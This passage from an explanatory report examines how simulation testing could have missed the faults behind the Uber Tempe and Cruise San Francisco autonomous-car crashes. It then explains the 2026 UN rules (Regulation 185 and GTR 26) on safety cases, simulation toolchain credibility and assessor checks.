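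- The run would have had to continue after the first contact. Once the car has hit someone, it has already violated the minimum-distance requirement, so a tester could reasonably end the run there and never see the car pull over.
- The pedestrian's body would have had to resist the car's movement. In the real crash this resistance eventually caused the car to stop. If the simulated car could pass through her, the pullover would look harmless.

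A map error can also disappear in simulation. If engineers build the simulated street from the car's own map, the mislabelled edge becomes the true edge of the simulated lane, and pulling over looks correct.

A simpler test could have exposed the most dangerous decision without simulating a human body. The simulator could signal an impact, give the car unreliable data on the person's position, and run for another ten seconds. The car would fail the test if it drove off during that time.

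These are all inferences from the documented faults. The NTSB describes Uber's road tests and the closed-course training of its operators, but no simulation of a comparable crossing before the crash. Exponent's analysis of the San Francisco crash doesn't describe an earlier simulation of that situation either. These omissions don't prove that the companies ran no such simulations, especially since Exponent's report is heavily redacted and leaves out Cruise's safety processes.

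### Missing scenario, wrong requirement or inadequate simulation

When a car passes its tests and then crashes, there are at least three possible explanations. The testers may never have run the relevant scenario. They may have run it with a requirement that accepted dangerous behaviour. Or the scenario and the requirement may have been right, but the simulator left out whatever caused the failure. A developer who only adds the crash to the list of scenarios fixes the first problem, but the car may still wrongly pass because of the other two.

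The faults in the left column of the table are documented. The other columns are inferences about what tests would have needed, because the documents do not show which tests the companies had run.

| Fault | Test that could have exposed it | Gap to guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's history | A crossing in which her classification changes | Inadequate simulation, if perception is perfect |
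| It would not brake hard just to soften an impact | A pedestrian who appears too late, judged by impact speed | Wrong requirement |
| Cruise's car sped up towards a pedestrian in a crosswalk | An ordinary crossing, judged by traffic law | Wrong requirement |
| It did not consider that the Nissan might hit her | A collision in the next lane | Missing scenario |
| It mistook a frontal impact for a side impact | A person lying against the bumper | Missing scenario, or inadequate simulation if the lidar sees everything |
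| It moved off without locating the person it had hit | An impact followed by unreliable tracking | Wrong requirement |

The crosswalk would have been the easiest of these to test. The Cruise car accelerated by 8 miles per hour while the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before the car arrived. That prediction was correct, so the car would have passed a test that counted only collisions. Koopman notes that California law requires drivers to take due care when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk, including by slowing down. The car would probably have failed a test that included this requirement, even with no Nissan in the scenario. NHTSA also identified two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks, so the problem was recognizable apart from the crash.

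It is more debatable whether the pullover itself reflects a wrong requirement. Cruise treated the fault as an error in its collision program, since the car would have made an emergency stop if the program had located the impact correctly. Koopman argues that after probably hitting a pedestrian and losing track of her, the car should at least have waited for a remote assistant's approval. His rule is safer because it would still work when the collision program is wrong. A car waiting for approval could block traffic or an ambulance after a minor bump, but this car had been stationary for only a twentieth of a second before it began to pull over.

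### Simulating the crash again to check a repair

All three companies involved ran simulations after the crashes. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and direction to test whether its emergency braking, which Uber had switched off, would have prevented the Tempe crash. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Braking often helped by giving her time to walk clear of the car, an effect that only a closed-loop simulation can include.

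However, Volvo assumed ideal sensors, which is generous for a crash in which another company's software could not consistently identify what was ahead. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organization, provides better evidence. It used the same model of Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The real car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber revised its software to keep an object's history when the classification changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the impact. Uber then simulated the crash with a version from September 2018. In the simulation, the new software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres, began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, and avoided her.

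This result shows that the new version could handle a simulation of that particular crossing. The NTSB doesn't describe variations like Volvo's or a comparison of the simulated sensor data with the originals. That comparison matters because a cleaner simulated image could itself have produced the correct classification. The NTSB also doesn't mention a run of the old software in the same simulation, which would have been a useful control. If the old software had also recognized and avoided the woman, the test could not have shown that the repair made the difference.

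Cruise says in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that it spent about three weeks reviewing driving data and running "extensive simulation tests" to find out when the fault could recur. It estimated one collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that with the update, the car in San Francisco would have remained stationary.

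The recall report doesn't explain how Cruise established this or calculated the rate. Cruise probably based its claim about the update on simulation. The rate must also depend on how often other drivers knock pedestrians into a car's path, which is hard to estimate from ordinary driving data. Cruise acknowledged some uncertainty by giving a tenfold range.

Road tests could easily have missed such a fault. Even at the higher rate, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it.

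For a repair of this kind, developers should first show that the old software fails in the simulated crash as it did on the road. They can then vary the person's position, the direction of the impact and the quality of the tracking, and test the new software on variations they did not use while repairing it. They also need to repeat ordinary drives, because software that keeps the car still after every suspected contact may leave it stopped in a junction when a plastic bag hits its bumper.

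### How obvious were the scenarios?

A crash scenario is easy to describe afterward but hard to pick out beforehand from an enormous number of possible scenarios, most of which will never happen. According to the law firm's report, Cruise employees called the demand that their car track a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Their reaction is understandable for this exact sequence of events, since few testers would have proposed a pedestrian who stops for oncoming traffic, lands in the next lane after a collision and raises one leg outside the lidar's blind area.

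Before the Tempe crash, by contrast, Uber's operators had routinely encountered pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had used motorized dummies to train them for it. The company's vehicles had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber could have included people crossing the road in its requirements and tests without foreseeing this particular woman or her bicycle.

Testers can also prepare for crashes that they cannot describe in detail. For example, they can require that a car not drive off after hitting something it cannot locate, whether another car knocked a person into its path, the person fell, or the car failed to detect them. They could test this with impacts from many directions and deliberately poor tracking data. These tests might not have included the San Francisco sequence, but they could have exposed the decision that made that crash worse.

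## The 2026 United Nations rules on simulation evidence

Waymo chose its own criteria for judging whether its simulator was realistic enough. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the United Nations body that writes common technical rules for vehicles, adopted rules requiring manufacturers to justify such choices to an assessor. The rules come in two parallel versions, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because the forum works under two treaties and several large car markets have joined only one of them.

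### Two treaties and two timetables

Regulation 185 comes under a 1958 agreement on vehicle approval. In countries that apply a regulation under this agreement, an approval authority checks each new type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and the other countries recognize the approval. The EU, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to the agreement. The United States and China do not, but they have joined the 1998 agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation.

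Reports differ on when Regulation 185 takes effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected it to take effect in roughly a month, while Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* gives January 2027. The official notice, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July with the text still labelled a draft, supports the later date. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation counts as adopted and takes effect six months after the notice, around 30 January 2027. A country that objects, or gives notice that it will not apply the regulation from that date, need not apply it.

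The Global Technical Regulation has no comparable date. The forum's session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), lists 12 parties that voted for it on 24 June, including the United States, China and the EU, and three that abstained. The vote put the text in a global registry but did not make it law anywhere. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party should then start its own process for adopting all or part of it. A party that decides it cannot do so tells the forum why in writing.

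| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 agreement | 1998 agreement |
| Who has to apply it | Parties that neither object nor opt out | Nobody directly; each party decides through its national process |
| Takes effect | About 30 January 2027, if not blocked | On whatever date national law sets |
| Who checks the evidence | An approval authority, or a test organization it appoints | Depends on the country |

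According to Foretellix, Regulation 185 covers vehicles from Level 3 upwards, so it does not apply to systems that only assist a driver.

### The evidence a manufacturer has to submit

Older vehicle regulations often specify a test and a pass mark. In March 2026, Japan's representative, speaking for the group that drafted the new rules, told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on such tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) reproduces his remarks. According to UN News, the general standard is driving at least as well as a competent human driver, with no unreasonable risk.

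A safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to find and control risks, from the first design to the last car on the road. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a draft in which this system includes periodic independent audits, internal and external. These audits examine the company more than the car. At Uber, for example, an auditor could have asked what the company had changed after it caught operators breaking its phone rules.

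The test results come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, which the rules call pillars. Foretellix quotes a paragraph under which the assessor checks whether their combined coverage is enough to support the manufacturer's claims. A manufacturer can therefore use track tests to fill a gap in its simulations, but it has to show that they fill it.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a pedestrian crossing, it might run as follows:

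1. The car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians in its operational design domain.
2. It did so in simulated crossings that cover the relevant conditions.
3. The simulator predicts the real car's behaviour in those conditions.
4. Physical tests support the third statement.

If the third statement is false, even a perfect result in the second supports no conclusion. The legal requirement for a safety case matters because the manufacturer must write down the assumption about the simulator, so an assessor can challenge it.

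The safety case must also explain how the manufacturer found its scenarios, which have to include normal driving, critical situations that call for prompt action, and failures such as a broken sensor. Manufacturers also have to consider animals, whose behaviour an annex describes in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Sentient Futures, an organization taking part in the talks, proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group left the question for a later meeting.

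Foretellix, which sells software for measuring coverage, emphasizes that the manufacturer must state its method, metrics and targets for "reasonable" coverage of the operational design domain. It concludes that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but this does not appear in any of the paragraphs it quotes, and real-road testing is one of the three pillars.

The coverage requirement partly meets Sifakis's demand, but it lets the manufacturer choose the criterion. A company that lists only five attributes and covers every pair of their values could report 100% coverage, the same as a company that does this for 32 attributes. The assessor would have to notice that the shorter list left out, for example, the angle of the sun.

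According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft requires manufacturers to monitor their cars after approval and report critical and significant occurrences. The cars also carry a data recorder. A late change to the Global Technical Regulation requires camera images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. In Tempe, the images would have covered the whole period from the first detection of the pedestrian to the collision. In San Francisco, a window centred on the Cruise car's first impact would have ended almost two seconds before the car finally stopped.

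### What makes a simulation toolchain credible

The rules use the term "toolchain" because a simulator is rarely a single program. It may combine a vehicle model from one supplier and a sensor model from another with the company's own programs for generating scenarios and scoring the results. Sidley reports that the draft requires toolchains to be credible and understood well enough that others can rely on their results and know their limits. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, were already meant to provide criteria for assessing results from virtual toolchains.

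**Manufacturers must document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations.** An amendment of June 2026, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, explicitly added this duty. The session report lists the amendment among the documents adopted on 24 June, so it is part of the Global Technical Regulation. Regulation 185 had its own late changes. The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) mentions amended paragraphs but doesn't name this requirement. Regulation 185 very probably contains the same duty, because Canada's representative described identical technical requirements under both agreements as the guiding idea.

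The word "each" matters because a company might use one toolchain that supplies perfect object positions to test planning, and another that renders camera images. The first can support claims about merging but not about detecting pedestrians. Even simulators that render images can give very different results for the same network, as they did in the junction experiments.

**Physical tests show how much the simulation differs from reality.** A company can declare only the limitations it knows about, and comparing the simulation with physical tests can reveal others. The Munich team, for example, discovered its simulated car's steering error by replaying the real car's commands. The comparison has to cover the conditions in which the manufacturer wants to use the simulator.

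**Each result has to be traceable to specific versions of the software and files used to produce it.** These include at least the driving software, the simulator, the scenario files and the scoring program, which can all change separately. If engineers improve the simulator's tyre model after comparing the simulator with physical tests, the comparison no longer describes the simulator they are using. They have to repeat the comparison or show that the change makes no difference. They also need to keep the old version so that an assessor can reproduce earlier results.

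Finally, the assessor reviews the toolchain and the evidence. Sidley says authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. Foretellix quotes a paragraph under which assessors examine the coverage, consistency and relevance of the manufacturer's tests. Relevance is the hardest to judge, because it depends on whether a simulator's known errors could change the result in the given scenario.

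An unfinished guidance document explains how to apply these rules and includes a framework for judging simulation credibility. It adds no new obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date. If Regulation 185 takes effect in January, authorities could receive the first applications about two months before they have agreed guidance on judging them. Some governments wanted to finish the document earlier, but others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt their national consultations.

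### A worked example: pedestrians crossing in rain

Suppose a manufacturer wants approval for a robotaxi that drives at up to 50 km/h in rain of up to 10 mm/h. It submits 2,000 simulations of a pedestrian crossing the road, and the car stays at least one metre from the pedestrian in all of them.

The first thing to check is the road surface. At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 12.1 metres. On a wet road it might manage only 5 metres per second squared and need 19.3. If the simulator had used the dry value by mistake, a simulated car that stops exactly one metre short of the pedestrian would correspond to a real one that reaches her at

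√(13.9² − 2 × 5 × 13.1) ≈ 7.9 metres per second,

or about 28 km/h. A single wrong number in the vehicle model would turn a pass into a serious accident.

Rain also changes what the sensors record. Drops settle on the camera, other cars throw up spray, and headlights reflect off the road. The manufacturer has to state which of these effects its simulator includes, and should also disclose where the detector's training images came from. If the same program drew the rain in both the training data and the test, the detector may have learned to detect objects through that program's rain, and a pass would be weak evidence that it can do so in real rain.

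Next, the manufacturer could repeat 40 of the crossings on a track with sprinklers and a dummy pedestrian. For each crossing i it would calculate

e_i = d_sim,i − d_real,i,

where d is the smallest distance between car and pedestrian. A positive e_i means that the simulation was too optimistic. If the largest of the 40 errors is 1.5 metres, a cautious rule would accept a simulated pass only if

d_sim ≥ 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 metres.

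Runs between 1 and 2.5 metres would need a track test or a better simulator.

This margin still isn't a guarantee. If the 40 crossings are a random sample of the 2,000, a further crossing has a 1 in 41 chance of a larger error than any of them, or about 49 in 2,000. Most of those errors would probably be harmless because the car had plenty of room, but the manufacturer cannot tell which ones. It would also have to check the simulation's timing of when the car first detected the pedestrian and when it began to brake. Otherwise, the errors from a simulated detector that works too well and simulated brakes that are too weak could cancel out in the distances.

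The UN has not settled how large such a margin should be. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop listed uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues in extending virtual testing to other vehicle regulations. The workshop used the rules for automated driving as one model.

#### What the authority may test itself

The assessor can run or order tests to confirm the manufacturer's results. In April 2026, the European Commission proposed an explanation of this provision, which GlobalAutoRegs summarized. The choice of tests depends on the driving feature, its operational design domain and the scenarios in the safety case. Tests may be inside the domain, at its edge or outside it, and they may be virtual if they stay within the toolchain's scope.

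That last condition causes a problem in the rain example. The assessor will want to know what the car does when the rain reaches 12 millimetres per hour and it should stop driving. If the manufacturer validated its simulator only up to 10 millimetres per hour, the assessor can't use it to find out. A manufacturer that wants to use simulation at the edge of the domain therefore has to validate its simulator somewhat beyond the edge, or the assessor needs a physical test.

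A proposal from SAE International, the engineering society, went further. As GlobalAutoRegs summarizes it, the authority could point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence, ask for tests of them and vary the starting conditions. For example, an assessor might ask for a test with a pedestrian whose umbrella hides her head, or start the same crossing half a second later. Both this and the Commission's proposal date from the drafting stage, so they are better evidence of how participants understood the assessor's role than of what the final law says.

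A few confirmatory tests can easily miss a problem. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 simulated passes (2%) are false, and the assessor repeats 30 crossings at random on a wet track. The chance of finding at least one false pass is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%.

The assessor can improve these odds by choosing crossings close to ones that failed or nearly failed, since that was the warning sign that worked in the Lincoln tests. But the manufacturer has to hand over the near misses as well as the list of passes.

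#### What remains for monitoring

If the car has a fault that causes a collision in one of 10,000 rainy crossings, 2,000 random crossings would have only an 18% chance of producing a collision, even in a perfect simulator. A fleet that meets 500 pedestrians every rainy day would encounter the fault about once in 20 rainy days. Monitoring can also reveal effects that were missing from both the simulator and the track, such as three months of city dirt on a camera lens, or people running across to get out of the rain.

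Ideally, the company would learn of the fault from near misses. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarizes a European Commission study that tested warning measures on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American collection of recorded everyday driving. The study scored each measure by the probability that it ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88, and time to collision scored 0.83.

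Such measures can miss near collisions in a car with a neural detector, because the car calculates its time to collision from the objects it has detected. If it narrowly passes a pedestrian it never detected, its records may show an uneventful drive. To discover the near miss, the manufacturer would have to search the raw sensor data with a different program or rely on complaints.

### Regulation 157, China and the United States

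The earlier UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, covers only keeping a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. Because its scope is so narrow, it could describe the critical situations, mainly other vehicles cutting in or braking, and specify which ones a careful driver would avoid. Regulation 185 has to apply equally to a motorway lorry and a robotaxi outside a school, so it could hardly list every test. The drawback of this flexibility is that outsiders can look up what a car approved under Regulation 157 had to handle, but under Regulation 185 much of that information will be in the manufacturer's safety case.

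China's counterpart is a mandatory national standard, GB 44721-2026. China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that the national rules build on the draft Global Technical Regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions. More detail makes it easier for an authority to compare two manufacturers, but it also gives developers a known set of tests to tune their cars for.

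The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but voting for it did not amount to adopting it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and no authority approves a car before sale. NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft was technically sound and whether it conflicted with existing standards. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* also describes separate research in which the agency examined how 81 of those standards apply to new vehicle designs, especially automated ones.

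A federal performance standard for automated driving would need its own rulemaking. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027. A company that ignored a voluntary chapter on simulation could still sell its cars, so for now the UN rules will have more force in Europe and Japan than in the United States, where Waymo operates.

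### Can authorities check a simulator?

Supporters expect the rules to spare manufacturers a different procedure in every country. UN News quotes the UN as arguing that this gives manufacturers clarity and consumers confidence. OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and their suppliers, say the safety-case approach ensures a high level of safety and leaves room for innovation. The point about innovation is plausible for simulation in particular, because a regulation that prescribed one method of rendering images in 2026 might be obsolete before the first car was approved.

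The FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations, welcomed the adoption, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls the rules the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as the definitive validation of the technology. The forum seems to agree that the framework will evolve. Its working group expects at least two rounds of amendments, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and has to deliver its proposals by January 2029.

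The most serious doubt is whether the assessors can judge the evidence. Authorities that used to measure braking distances now have to decide whether a sensor model is realistic enough for a neural network, which researchers still disagree about. The workshop on virtual testing listed the qualifications of authorities and test organizations among its open issues. The manufacturer also knows far more about its simulator than the assessor does, and it chooses what to submit. British officials raised a related concern about approving a driving system separately from the car, which would suit suppliers that sell one system to several carmakers. They noted that information might be withheld and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

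Under mutual recognition, if one authority accepts a poor comparison between simulation and track tests, the approval can carry over to countries whose own experts might have rejected the comparison. A stricter authority elsewhere helps only if it learns about the problem. To encourage consistent practice, the UN has set up a workshop, due to run until November 2028, where authorities can compare how they apply the rules.

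The text also needs revision. In September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements that have no matching instructions for the assessor, and instructions that match no requirement. Given such a gap, one authority could skip the check and another could invent its own.

End-to-end networks are even harder to assess. Japan has proposed discussing them separately because their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour is hard to reproduce and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The assessor also cannot replace the simulated images with correct object positions, as is possible with a modular car, and so has to judge how realistic the images are before accepting any result.
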